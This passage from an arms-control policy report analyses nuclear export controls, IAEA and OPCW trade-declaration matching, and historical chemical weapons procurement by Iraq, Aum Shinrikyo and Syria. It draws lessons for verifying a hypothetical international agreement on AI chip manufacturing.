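Goods below the cut-offs can still need a licence. Since 2004, the guidelines have included a catch-all control, under which national law should require authorisation for unlisted goods that are, or may be, intended for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity". The clause does not mention unsafeguarded enrichment or reprocessing, although governments can write broader rules into their own law. A catch-all control also depends on somebody suspecting the forbidden use before the goods are exported.

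### Refusals and the no-undercut rule

When a government refuses a dual-use sale, it sends the other participants a denial notice. Under the "no-undercut rule", they must consult that government before approving a similar sale, so that a second supplier doesn't unknowingly take business the first turned down. They can still approve the sale after hearing the first government's reasons.

Denial notices can also influence decisions about later sales. Under Part 1, suppliers should be especially cautious about sending sensitive nuclear goods to a country if more than one government has active denial notices against buyers there. A refused order for valves can therefore affect a later application for enrichment equipment.

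The scheme records failed purchases, but the guidelines do not require participants to notify each other of ordinary dual-use sales they approve. If a buyer spreads its order across five countries and every application succeeds, no denial notice reveals the total. An inspectorate looking for an undeclared fab would need records of approvals as well as refusals, since the fab's equipment would come from approved purchases.

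In 2008, the Group made an exception for India, allowing nuclear exports to its safeguarded civilian facilities even though India has nuclear weapons and does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. In return, participants tell one another which transfers to India they have approved, which shows that suppliers can share approvals when they want to.

### No public declarations and no binding law

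The Group's participants share information about refusals and suspicious purchases with one another, and their meetings are confidential. The Group does not collect public declarations from states or carry out inspections. Britain has written both lists into its own law. The UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) marks entries from the Trigger List with a T and those from the dual-use list with an N. Exporters who ignore these entries break British law, though Britain could remove them without violating any treaty with the Group.

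National lists can also differ because governments update them at different times. The Nuclear Suppliers Group usually agrees changes by consensus every year and posts them on its website. Every three years, it sends them to the IAEA for official publication. According to the Group's *Guidelines* page, governments can adopt the changes at either point. The IAEA published the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 together on 21 April 2026, so a country that waited for the official version could have applied the older list for nearly three years after a competitor updated its own.

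Countries outside the Group have complained for decades that its suppliers write the rules for everyone else. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025) reports that developing states believe export controls infringe their right to peaceful technology. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions making this criticism in 2021, 2022 and 2024, with growing support. China submitted them, even though it participates in the Group. The Group replies that its own participants must give the same assurances as other buyers, and that almost all refusals have involved states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. A supplier group for chip inputs would probably meet stronger objections, because many more countries buy chip-making equipment than enrichment equipment.

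### Reports to the IAEA

The IAEA learns about equipment exports mainly through the Additional Protocol, whose standard text is the agency's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997). Article 2.a.(ix) requires states to report every export of equipment or non-nuclear material listed in Annex II, including what the item is, the quantity, where in the receiving state the buyer intends to use it, and the date of export. States must report each quarter's exports within 60 days of the quarter's end.

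These reports are much more useful for tracing a shipment than the Convention's annual trade totals because they describe individual exports and give a destination within the country. They also arrive sooner, with a longest normal wait of about five months, for an item exported on 1 January and reported at the end of May, compared with nearly 15 months under the Convention.

The importing state doesn't file a matching report, but if the IAEA asks it to confirm the exporter's report, it has 60 days to answer. This greatly reduces paperwork, but the IAEA has to decide which shipments to ask about. If the exporter never reported the sale, the IAEA has no report to ask the importer to confirm. An exporting country without an Additional Protocol in force has no duty under this article, and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty can choose which of the Protocol's measures to accept.

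An older voluntary reporting scheme partly fills these gaps. The IAEA's Board endorsed it in 1993, before the Protocol existed. Participating states tell the agency about their nuclear material and their trade in specified equipment and non-nuclear material. They report imports as well as exports, so the agency can sometimes compare both sides' reports of a transfer without asking for them. But a state planning to deceive the agency can stay out of the scheme. The Protocol made export reporting compulsory for the states that joined it, and its Annex II was developed from the voluntary scheme's list.

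### A reporting list fixed in 1997

Annex II of the Additional Protocol closely matched the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List when the IAEA Board approved the Protocol in 1997. Annex II has not changed since, but the Group has revised the Trigger List many times. One review that ended in 2013 produced 54 amendments to the Group's two lists. A government can therefore require a licence for an item under current rules but have no duty to report its export to the IAEA.

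The gap can be large, as it is for reactor-grade graphite. Annex II requires a report only when exports to one country exceed 30 tonnes in 12 months, whereas the Trigger List now applies above 1 kg. A supplier could therefore license 25 tonnes for a reactor without having to tell the agency. Annex II's section on reactors also ends with coolant pumps, while the Trigger List goes on to cover the structures inside the reactor vessel, heat exchangers, neutron detectors and external thermal shields.

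New Protocols still follow the 1997 model. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Aanvullend Protocol bij de Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (2025), an agreement for its Caribbean territories, repeats the model's export-reporting duty almost word for word.

The simplest proposal is to update the annex. Article 16 of the Protocol lets the IAEA's Board amend it on the advice of a working group of experts open to all member states. Amendments take effect four months later without new ratification. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol in Support of Nuclear Governance*, a 2022 VCDNP paper by Noah Mayhew, discusses the annexes. Governments could also report voluntarily against the current Trigger List without waiting for the Board.

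The obstacle to an amendment is more political than legal. States that already object to the Group would have to accept its newer entries as reporting duties, and every addition creates work for national authorities. Linking a treaty's reporting list automatically to the Trigger List would keep the two identical but raise the same difficulty, because 48 governments would then be writing obligations for all the other parties.

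The IAEA's Board can amend Annex II but has no deadline for doing so. An AI agreement could give its governing body the same power and also require it to vote on revisions every year or two.

### A centrifuge rotor and a pressure transducer

Suppose a manufacturer wants to export 200 complete rotor assemblies to a civilian enrichment plant in a country without nuclear weapons. A rotor assembly is the thin-walled cylinder, or set of joined cylinders, that spins uranium gas inside a centrifuge. It is on the Trigger List because it is made for enrichment.

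The manufacturer applies for a licence, and its government asks the buyer's government for the formal assurances. Enrichment equipment must also meet stricter conditions than other Trigger List items. The receiving state must be complying fully with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and following the Group's guidelines. It must also have an Additional Protocol in force, or apply an approved regional system of accounting for nuclear material until it does. The supplying government should seek a legally binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20%, and should avoid sharing rotor-manufacturing know-how. It consults the other participants about the terms before the transfer begins.

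If the government grants the licence and the rotors leave on 10 February 2027, the government must report the export to the IAEA by 30 May. Complete rotor assemblies are in Annex II, so the gap between the lists does not affect this export. If the agency asks the importing state on 15 June to confirm the delivery, the answer is due by 14 August. The importing state would need the supplier's consent to send the rotors on to a third country.

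Suppose a chip factory in the same country orders 200 pressure transducers, gauges that turn pressure into an electrical signal. Each measures absolute pressure up to 10 kilopascals, about a tenth of atmospheric pressure, with an error of no more than 0.5% of that range. The sensors and seals are made of nickel. The dual-use list covers these gauges because they have corrosion-resistant parts, a range below 13 kilopascals and an accuracy better than 1%. With an error of 2%, they would fall outside the entry.

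The factory signs a statement that the gauges are for its deposition machines and gives its address. The seller's government also obtains the assurance against nuclear use and checks whether a factory of that size could need 200 gauges and whether another participant has refused a similar order. If one has, the two governments consult. Smugglers have diverted such gauges to enrichment programmes, and an order's price is little help in spotting this because controlled transducers typically cost only $1,000 to $3,000 each, according to the US Department of Energy's *Pressure Transducers and Regulators*.

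If the government approves the order, the gauges are exported without a report to the IAEA, because Annex II does not include dual-use goods. If the government refuses, it notifies the other participants. The end-user statement stays with the exporting government. If the factory later moves 50 gauges to another site, neither the IAEA nor the Group has a record that would reveal the move.

### Chip-factory items on the dual-use list

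Enrichment plants and chip factories both handle corrosive gases at low pressure, so they need some of the same equipment. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas inside a centrifuge, attacks many metals, as do several gases used to etch wafers and clean chambers. The table compares the cut-offs in the 2023 dual-use list with what a chip factory typically uses.

| Item | What the dual-use list covers | Use in chip-making | Overlap |
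|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transducers | Accurate absolute-pressure gauges with corrosion-resistant sensors and seals | Measuring pressure in deposition and etching chambers | Large |
| Chlorine trifluoride | All of it, with no minimum quantity | Cleaning deposition chambers | Complete |
| Mass spectrometers | Several types that can measure ions as heavy as uranium at high resolution | Checking process chemicals for traces of metal | Large |
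| Pulsed carbon dioxide lasers | Infrared lasers above 500 watts with more than 250 pulses a second, each under 200 nanoseconds | Producing the light in EUV machines | Probably large |
| Vacuum pumps | Inlets of at least 380 mm and speeds of at least 15,000 litres a second | Emptying process chambers | Small, as most chamber pumps are slower |
| Scroll pumps | Bellows-sealed pumps that move at least 50 cubic metres an hour and have listed materials in contact with the gas | Supporting other vacuum pumps | Partial |
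| Krypton fluoride lasers | Pulsed lasers above 500 watts | Older lithography machines | Small, as lithography versions are much weaker |
| Hafnium | The metal, and alloys and compounds with more than 60% hafnium by weight | Insulating layers in transistors | Partial |

Chlorine trifluoride is the clearest case. Its entry has no purity or quantity threshold, so a participating government should require a licence for any amount. By contrast, the list's entry for induction furnaces deliberately excludes those designed to process semiconductor wafers.

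The hafnium cut-off was written for the nuclear industry and can miss the forms that chip-makers buy. Nuclear engineers use hafnium to absorb neutrons, while chip-makers deposit thin layers of hafnium oxide as an insulator. The oxide is about 85% hafnium by weight, so the list covers it. But fabs often grow the layer from other compounds, such as hafnium tetrachloride, which is only about 56% hafnium and so needs no licence under this entry. Similarly, the list covers heavy hollow cylinders of tungsten metal, but not the tungsten hexafluoride gas that fabs use.

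Even where the overlap is large, nuclear licensing does not check for undeclared fabs. A licensing official will generally be reassured to see that pressure gauges are going to a chip factory, whereas an inspectorate for an AI agreement would want to know whether that factory was on its list of declared sites. End-user statements already give the location, so exporting governments could pass the inspectorate the addresses for chip-related items they license now, without waiting for a new control list.

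## Do matched import and export declarations reveal diversion?

Export licensing checks a buyer's claims before the goods leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention adds a later check, in which both governments declare the trade and the OPCW compares their figures. The figures don't match for about 70% of the larger trades. Poor record-keeping and incompatible national rules can explain many of these mismatches, so a mismatch is very weak evidence of diversion.

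### How the OPCW compares the two sides

States send the Technical Secretariat their national trade totals each year, and it pairs them by chemical and country. If one state declares that it exported 200 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to another, the Secretariat checks whether the other state declared importing about 200 tonnes. A gap counts as a transfer discrepancy only if it exceeds the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and one tonne for Schedule 2 precursors. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) distinguishes trade that only one state declares from trade that both declare but with figures too far apart.

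The table gives the OPCW's counts for 2019, 2022 and 2023. The 2019 counts are from the Stimson Center, which reproduces the OPCW's figures. The 2022 counts are from the OPCW's annual report for 2023, and the 2023 counts are from its annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025), which it issued nearly two years after the trade took place.

| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | States involved in discrepancies | Discrepant share of transfers above the threshold |
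|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 92 | 71% |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 94 | 71% |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 89 | 70% |

States declare yearly totals, so a "transfer" here presumably means a year's trade in one chemical between two countries, which may include many shipments. The 806 smaller transfers in 2023 could not produce a discrepancy, because two figures below the threshold cannot differ by more than the threshold.

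The discrepancy rate has barely changed. The counts for these three years show no clear rise, although the Stimson Center's *Reconciling Discrepancies in the International Trade of Dual-use Chemicals* describes an increasing number of discrepancies. *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) puts the share for 2023 at three-quarters, slightly above the share calculated from the OPCW's figures.

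Some trades have no second declaration to compare. The OPCW found that 124 states traded Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023, but only 102 filed declarations during 2024. At least 22 states therefore seem to have been counted only because a trading partner named them, though some may have traded too little to owe a declaration. The OPCW also reports that 72 states met the deadline for declaring their 2025 activities, down from 76 the year before.

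### Why honest trades fail to match

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes of discrepancies between import and export declarations. An official may enter litres instead of kilograms, or kilograms instead of tonnes. A correctly typed number can also be misread, because "1,500 tonnes" means 1.5 tonnes in countries that use a comma as the decimal point.

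Officials also confuse one chemical with another. In an example from the guidance, a state exports 35 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine and 31 tonnes of triethanolamine, both precursors of nitrogen mustard. It records 20 tonnes of the triethanolamine as methyldiethanolamine, so it declares 55 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine and 11 of triethanolamine. The importing state declares 20 and 32 tonnes, respectively. The two methyldiethanolamine figures differ by 35 tonnes, which counts as a discrepancy. Once the exporting state corrects its mistake, the gap shrinks to 15 tonnes, which is below the threshold, so the Secretariat no longer counts it and nobody has to explain it.

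Timing and geography can cause import and export declarations to differ even when everyone fills in the form correctly. If a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter counts it in one year and the importer in the next, so one legitimate shipment can create a discrepancy in both years. An exporter may also name a country that the cargo only passed through. Free ports and free trade zones create another gap, because the responsible government may not know that a scheduled chemical has moved through them.

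Mixtures can make import and export declarations differ. Some officials mistakenly declare the weight of a whole mixture instead of only the scheduled chemical in it. National rules also vary, because states may set stricter concentration limits than the Convention requires. In one example in the guidance, the exporting state counts mixtures containing more than 10% of a Schedule 2 precursor, while the importing state counts only those above 30%. For the same trade, the exporting state declares 25.8 tonnes and the importing state declares 21 tonnes, a gap of 4.8 tonnes. Both have followed the rules, so neither has to correct its declaration.

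Two governments with identical rules can still declare different totals for the same trade if they apply the reporting threshold to each company instead of the whole country. Several small exporters may each stay below one tonne while selling to an importer whose total exceeds it. In the guidance's example, the exporting state declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing state declares 2.6.

In the oddest case, an exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture that has its own number in the chemical registry, while the importer declares its two ingredients separately, as 22.6 tonnes and 35.4 tonnes. The totals agree, but the Secretariat's comparison produces three discrepancies because none of the three registry numbers appears in both declarations.

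A list of chip inputs would lead to many of the same mistakes. Suppliers sell process gases by volume, weight or cylinder, and photoresist is a mixture. Chip-making machines should be easier to match, because governments can report each one by its serial number.

### How states resolve a discrepancy

The Secretariat writes to the states concerned, asking them to check their records. Each state then chooses a cause for the discrepancy from a list on a form. If it reports a drafting error, a misidentified chemical or a wrong quantity, its reply can serve as an amendment to its declaration. A state that finds no mistake can choose "not identified", which confirms its original figure. If both states do this, the discrepancy remains.

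Some explanations for a mismatch are easy to test. If a shipment left in one year and arrived in the next, an equal gap in the opposite direction should appear in the second year. If the exporter named a transit country by mistake, the real destination's declaration should show an import that the exporter did not list. A claimed typing error is harder to check without the invoices and customs papers, which the yearly declarations do not include.

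The OPCW treats this work largely as a matter of improving national administration. Its staff train officials, and the annual meeting of national authorities in November 2024 covered best practices for resolving discrepancies. Participants came from 128 member states (OPCW, 2025).

No one appears to have publicly tied a transfer discrepancy to a weapons programme. This is limited evidence either way, because much of the correspondence is confidential and the OPCW's annual totals do not break discrepancies down by cause, size or outcome. But in Syria, where the OPCW has pursued a known false declaration, its experts have relied on interviews, site visits and samples.

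### How much a discrepancy should raise suspicion

Suppose that one in every 1,000 trades above the threshold involves a diversion that a state has misreported, and that every such diversion produces a discrepancy. Nearly all trades would then be honest, so the overall discrepancy rate implies that about 70% of honest trades also produce a discrepancy.

Out of 100,000 trades, 100 would then involve a misreported diversion, and all 100 would show a discrepancy. Of the 99,900 honest trades, 69,930 would also show one. An investigator who picks a discrepancy at random therefore has 100 chances in 70,030 of finding a diversion. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

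P(diversion | discrepancy) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.7) ≈ 0.0014

The discrepancy raises the probability of cheating from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 700. The starting figure is only an illustration, but the discrepancy multiplies the odds of any rare form of cheating by about 1.4 (1 divided by 0.7).

Better record-keeping would make the same test far more useful. The next table shows this by changing only the share of honest trades that fail to match.

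| Honest trades with a discrepancy | Chance that a discrepancy is a diversion |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 700 |
| 10% | 1 in 101 |
| 1% | 1 in 11 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 2 |

Following up on discrepancies could achieve part of this improvement without changing the declarations. If the Secretariat could clear nine out of ten honest discrepancies and never cleared a diversion by mistake, an unresolved discrepancy would have about a 1 in 71 chance of being a diversion. But a cheating state writes its own reply and can blame a typing error. The Secretariat can also look first at large discrepancies, dangerous chemicals and states with repeated problems. A missing 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol deserves more attention than a missing 31 tonnes of an industrial solvent ingredient, although each counts as one discrepancy.

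The calculation overstates how strongly a discrepancy suggests diversion, because it assumes that every misreported diversion creates one. A state could buy 29 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical from each of five countries and declare none of it. It would have failed to declare 145 tonnes as required, but no gap with any single supplier would exceed the 30-tonne threshold for a discrepancy. If fewer than 70% of misreported diversions produced a discrepancy, finding one would slightly lower the suspicion of diversion, because honest traders would have discrepancies more often than cheats. A chip regime could reduce this problem by adding up small purchases from all suppliers before applying a threshold.

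### Diversion after an honest import

Comparing import and export declarations can catch only a state that lies about the trade itself. If a state honestly declares importing 300 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 precursor of sarin, and later moves 50 tonnes to a secret laboratory, its declaration still matches the exporter's because both cover only what crossed the border.

For Schedule 3 chemicals, the Secretariat has no consumption figures that might reveal the diversion. For a Schedule 2 chemical, the state would have to account for consumption at a declared plant, but it could inflate that figure by the amount it had diverted. Somebody would then need to examine the plant's records to detect the discrepancy.

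For a state with a plausible civilian industry, the safest way to cheat may be to declare the import truthfully and then divert it, since a false declaration risks not matching the exporter's. Two governments that agree to hide a trade can also avoid a discrepancy by both leaving it out of their declarations.

### What industry inspections found in 2024

Inspectors can look inside a plant, so routine visits might catch diversion that trade figures miss. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the Convention's term for doubts that the Director-General must take up with the state, but they raised issues needing further attention at 11 sites. After 108 of the inspections, they recommended that the state provide further information in its declarations. Errors in declarations led to three more visits, to sites that did not qualify for inspection.

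The results for 2023 were similar. Across 196 inspections, the OPCW recorded no uncertainties but 10 cases needing further attention and 116 recommendations for fuller declarations. Like the trade statistics, these findings suggest that many governments struggle to produce complete and accurate data.

Coverage in 2024 varied greatly between categories.

| Category | Sites declared | Sites open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected |
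|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

At that pace, inspectors would need about five and a half years to make as many visits as there are inspectable Schedule 2 sites, and 37 years for Schedule 3. They also spent longer at the riskier plants. Schedule 2 inspections averaged 18 inspector-days (one inspector working for one day), compared with about eight at other chemical production facilities. Only six of the 200 inspections included sampling and analysis.

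Finding no diversion in 200 visits puts a rough limit on cheating at declared sites. If 1.5% of sites were diverting chemicals and inspectors always noticed, 200 random visits would have about a 5% chance of finding no case. But that would still be about 76 of the 5,072 inspectable sites. The evidence for Schedule 3 is much weaker, since ten random visits would find nothing 60% of the time even if one site in 20 was cheating. These limits are optimistic because real inspectors will miss some diversion and the OPCW does not choose sites purely at random.

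The sample also contains only sites that states have declared. It excludes trading companies that import and store a chemical without processing it, as well as secret laboratories.

Inspection numbers have not fully recovered from the pandemic. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. The UK government supported a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). That would add 41 visits a year, but even if all of them went to Schedule 3 sites, inspectors would reach only about 14% of those sites in a year.

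### Matching shipments one at a time

The IAEA tracks nuclear material much more closely than the OPCW tracks chemicals. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state reports changes in the stock of nuclear material at each facility or accounting area. For a shipment, the report identifies the batch, its quantity, the date and its destination. The receiving state reports the batch when it arrives. These reports are due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change took place, so the IAEA can normally look for an unmatched shipment within a few months, while the OPCW has to wait for annual totals.

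Pairing these reports, known as transit matching, still takes work because a recipient may split, combine or rename batches. In 2016 the US Department of Energy commissioned its Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to study whether shared digital ledgers could help with safeguards. The laboratory considered six possible uses and picked out transit matching as promising, according to *Developing An Electronic Distributed Ledger For Transit Matching*. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) describes the technical work that followed.

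The larger advantage of nuclear accounting is that it continues after delivery. Operators periodically measure their stock, and inspectors compare it with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and sends out 36 kg, it should have 104 kg left. If inspectors find only 100 kg, 4 kg is missing, even though the exporting and importing countries both reported the delivery correctly. Inspectors must then judge whether the difference is larger than normal measurement error. The OPCW has no such discrepancy to investigate when a precursor is honestly imported and later disappears.

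Schedule 1 transfers under the Convention provide some evidence that reporting individual shipments improves matching. According to the OPCW, both governments notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. They did so for 9 of the 10 in 2022, making 37 of 39 over the two years. This is an easier test than comparing annual quantities, and a few dozen closely watched shipments are much simpler to handle than half a million tonnes of industrial chemicals. Still, a regime for EUV lithography machines would resemble the Schedule 1 trade more than the Schedule 3 trade, since each machine is expensive enough to justify its own report.

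### Digital remedies

The most basic remedy is to exchange declarations electronically instead of on paper. States have traditionally exchanged classified declarations with the OPCW by diplomatic pouch, which causes delays. They have been able to use the electronic Secure Information Exchange System since 2014. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), 69 states had registered as of 21 April 2026, and they had used the system to send 42 of the 72 declarations then received for 2025. The Secretariat also used it to send discrepancy letters to 44 states in 2025.

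Progress on the software that handles this data has been slow. In its annual report for 2023, the OPCW expected to finish modernising its industry verification database by the end of 2025. A year later the project was about 40% complete, and the OPCW had moved the target to the end of 2026. It had also paused work on a new analytics platform, citing other priorities. Electronic filing can speed up replies and remove some copying errors, but it does not make two governments use the same concentration limit.

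A shared ledger would change the process more. In a distributed ledger, several parties hold synchronised copies of one record, so a participant cannot later alter an entry unnoticed. The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, has applied the idea to chemical transfers in its MATCH (Monitoring and Tracking Chemicals) project. Companies and national authorities share data about each transfer on a single ledger, so exporter and importer no longer compile separate totals months later. This should remove many discrepancies caused by typing errors, confused units and year-end shipments.

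The Stimson Center (2023) tested the first version in a simulation with fictional countries, guided by real trade data and national laws, and concluded that the technology could reduce discrepancies. The Stimson Center's *What is MATCH ‘2.0′?* describes a later version, also built around fictional companies and governments, with a "World Authority" as the international body. The Stimson Center's *MATCH 2.0 Enters Demonstration and Live Testing Phase* announces the project's next stage. These trials show that the software can handle realistic transactions, but they cannot show whether rival governments would trust it with commercial secrets or whether companies would enter every sale.

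In 2020 the Stimson Center, Finland's nuclear regulator and the University of New South Wales developed a similar tool, a prototype ledger for tracking nuclear material within a country. The Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Prototype* presents it as the first of its kind. A national ledger could record movements after import, which a ledger limited to cross-border trade would miss.

Even then, the ledger's accuracy depends on what people enter. If a fab reports that it used 40 drums of photoresist when it used 30 and hid the other 10, every copy of the ledger will contain the same false figure. Exposing it would still take inspectors with access to the fab's production records.

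## Have chemical controls caught secret weapons programmes?

Trade declarations did not expose any of the best-known secret chemical weapons programmes. Iraq and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo drew attention mainly by using their weapons. Foreign intelligence agencies had long suspected Syria, but it declared a stockpile only after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013. Export controls slowed Iraq's purchases and raised their cost, however, and purchase records later helped inspectors work out what it had hidden.

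These cases are a poor test of matching import and export declarations, because the Convention did not require both an importing and an exporting government to declare any of the known purchases to the OPCW. Iraq and Aum bought their precursors before the Convention entered into force in 1997, and Syria must have bought the precursors for its declared stockpile before it joined in 2013.

### Iraq's brokers and the Australia Group

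Iraq bought about 95% of the precursors for its chemical agents abroad, according to *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, part of a history by UNMOVIC, the UN's inspection commission for Iraq. More than 200 foreign suppliers contributed to its chemical, biological and missile programmes. Some knew what their goods were for, but many did not. Iraq had little need to deceive them at first, because no international trade controls covered dual-use chemicals in the 1970s and early 1980s. Its chemical weapons programme signed ordinary contracts with suppliers.

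After a UN mission found in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq War, several governments began to require licences for exports of certain precursors. In 1985 they formed the Australia Group, an informal group that coordinates these national controls, and later in the decade its members extended the controls to chemical plant and equipment. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it is not based on a treaty. Its list includes some chemicals that are not in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, such as hydrogen fluoride, which is needed to make sarin but also has many industrial uses.

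By the late 1980s, Iraq's programme was running short of precursors and equipment, which UNMOVIC attributes largely to the new controls in the countries where Iraq preferred to buy. Iraq responded by moving much of its buying to countries that had no such controls or did not enforce them. It also placed orders through the state organisation for oil refining so that they looked like purchases for the oil industry.

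For more sensitive goods, Iraq used a chain of intermediaries. A broker with an office in a third country had a trading company there buy the chemical, using an end-user certificate that named that company or another front instead of Iraq. Freight firms then moved the cargo through one or more other countries to one of Iraq's neighbours, and an Iraqi transport company collected it. Iraq obtained over 1,000 tonnes of precursors this way. In one case, it used a false certificate to buy several hundred tonnes of a key precursor from a single supplier.

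Each extra intermediary and bank account added to the cost, although UNMOVIC does not estimate by how much. The commission concludes that licensing significantly slowed and limited Iraq's purchases but did not stop them. Its account draws on Iraq's 2002 declaration, so its description of the shortages may partly reflect what Iraq chose to disclose. Despite the shortages, Iraq had enough mustard gas and nerve agent to attack the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988, almost three years after the Australia Group first met.

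The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, during the 1980s, but a Dutch court did not convict him of complicity in war crimes until 2005.

Iraq also tried to buy more than it needed because it expected controls to tighten. A state that sees an AI agreement coming could likewise stockpile spare parts and photoresist, although many resists do not keep for long. Inspectors would therefore need an inventory of what each fab held when the agreement began.

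### What purchase records revealed in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and sent inspectors to check. Iraq hid what it could, but its purchases had left records in ministries and banks, and in supplier and transit countries, where Iraq could not destroy them. Inspectors asked foreign governments and companies for their sales records. They read serial numbers and shipping marks on equipment, went through accounts at Iraqi bank branches, and interviewed everyone from senior managers to truck drivers.

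Detailed information from suppliers helped the inspectors identify dozens of pieces of chemical processing equipment that Iraq had not declared. For the biological programme, they traced the packaging of some materials to a supplier, which told them how much bacterial growth medium it had sold to Iraq. The inspectors used those figures to press Iraq, which in 1995 admitted to parts of an offensive programme.

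Secrecy made the records more useful. Iraq knew that inspectors had obtained information from some of its suppliers, but not which suppliers or how much they had disclosed. It often named suppliers that the inspectors had never heard of, presumably because it could not tell which omissions they would notice. Foreign governments handed over their most sensitive information only once they trusted the inspectors to protect it. An inspectorate for chip inputs could likewise collect sales records from toolmakers without telling the buyer's government which records it held.

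However, the inspectors already knew that Iraq had made chemical weapons, and they had a Security Council mandate and access to the country. The purchase records helped them measure Iraq's programme, but using the same records to find an unknown programme would have been much harder, since each sale on its own could look like ordinary industrial trade.

In 1996 the Security Council added a system for monitoring new imports. Iraq and the supplier's government each had to notify the UN before a listed dual-use item was shipped. Inspectors could then check the goods at the border, in storage and at the factory that used them. They could also compare the notifications with Iraq's twice-yearly declarations. This system gave inspectors much earlier and more detailed information than the OPCW's annual trade totals provide, and it let them track the goods after delivery.

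UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq diverted any of its declared imports to forbidden programmes between 1996 and 1998. But in Iraqi factories, inspectors found listed goods that had never gone through the system. Iraq said the factories had bought them from private traders on the "local market". A hidden fab could similarly buy from a domestic distributor, so a chip regime would need records from traders as well as manufacturers.

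The inspectors left in December 1998. Supplier governments kept sending notifications, but Iraq did not submit the ones it prepared until 2002. During that time, Iraq imported at least 380 missile engines through trading companies and used some of the goods it bought in missiles that the UN later ruled illegal. UNMOVIC found no evidence that the dual-use chemicals and chemical equipment Iraq bought in those years went into weapons. The commission concluded that checking end-user certificates was not enough, and that national controls had to be combined with on-site inspections and notifications from both the supplying and importing countries.

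### Aum Shinrikyo's domestic purchases

In 1993 and 1994 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, used companies it controlled to buy sarin precursors from Japanese suppliers. Japan was a founding member of the Australia Group, but the Group's controls apply to exports, so they did not cover these domestic purchases. The Chemical Weapons Convention had opened for signature in January 1993 but did not enter into force until 1997.

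The Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. Neighbours of its compound near Mount Fuji complained of strange smells that July, and in November police scientists found a breakdown product of sarin in soil nearby. Detectives also traced sales of sarin ingredients to the cult's companies. When a newspaper reported the soil results on 1 January 1995, the cult got rid of most of its sarin and began to disguise its factory. It then made a new batch and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing more than a dozen people. Police raided the compound two days later.

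The sales records helped in this case, but they were sellers' own files, and police examined them only after people had died. Today's declarations would probably not have alerted the authorities any sooner. Aum used phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical, so Japan would not have had to declare the cult's consumption or its purchases from Japanese suppliers.

Aum made sarin in batches of tens of kilograms at most, but planned a factory to produce 70 tonnes. Each molecule of sarin needs the phosphorus from one molecule of phosphorus trichloride, which weighs almost the same, so 70 tonnes of sarin would take at least 69 tonnes of the precursor. An order of that size from a little-known company might have made a supplier suspicious, especially if the law had required suppliers to report large sales to new customers. Domestic sales records could raise suspicion in the same way if a state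 supplied an undeclared fab from its own photoresist or gas producers.

### Syria's suppliers before 2013

Syria was outside the Convention while it built up its stockpile, so it did not have to make declarations to the OPCW. Until 1997, only national export licensing restricted its purchases of precursors, and many of the licensing requirements did not exist in the early 1980s. Britain disclosed its companies' sales to Syria about 30 years after they took place. In July 2014 its foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that British companies had exported several hundred tonnes of nerve agent precursors to Syria in 1983, with further large shipments in 1985 and 1986. He thought it likely that Syria had used them to make nerve agents, including sarin.

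Later rules were stricter but left gaps. The fluorine compounds used to make sarin are on the Australia Group's list but not in the Convention's schedules, so the Convention's restrictions on trade with non-parties did not cover them. Germany's government said in 2013 that it had licensed the export of more than 100 tonnes of these compounds to Syria between 2002 and 2006, and that it believed they had gone to civilian uses.

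Syria also seems to have bought precursors covertly. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) reports an interview with Nidal Sheikhani, director of a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks. He said the old government used networks and shell companies in several countries to import precursors and evade international monitoring and sanctions. The report, from Syria's state news agency, gives no dates, companies or quantities. If the new government's documents include invoices for these imports, the OPCW could compare them with exporting countries' records to find out whether earlier declarations had contained any warning signs.

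### The isopropanol exports

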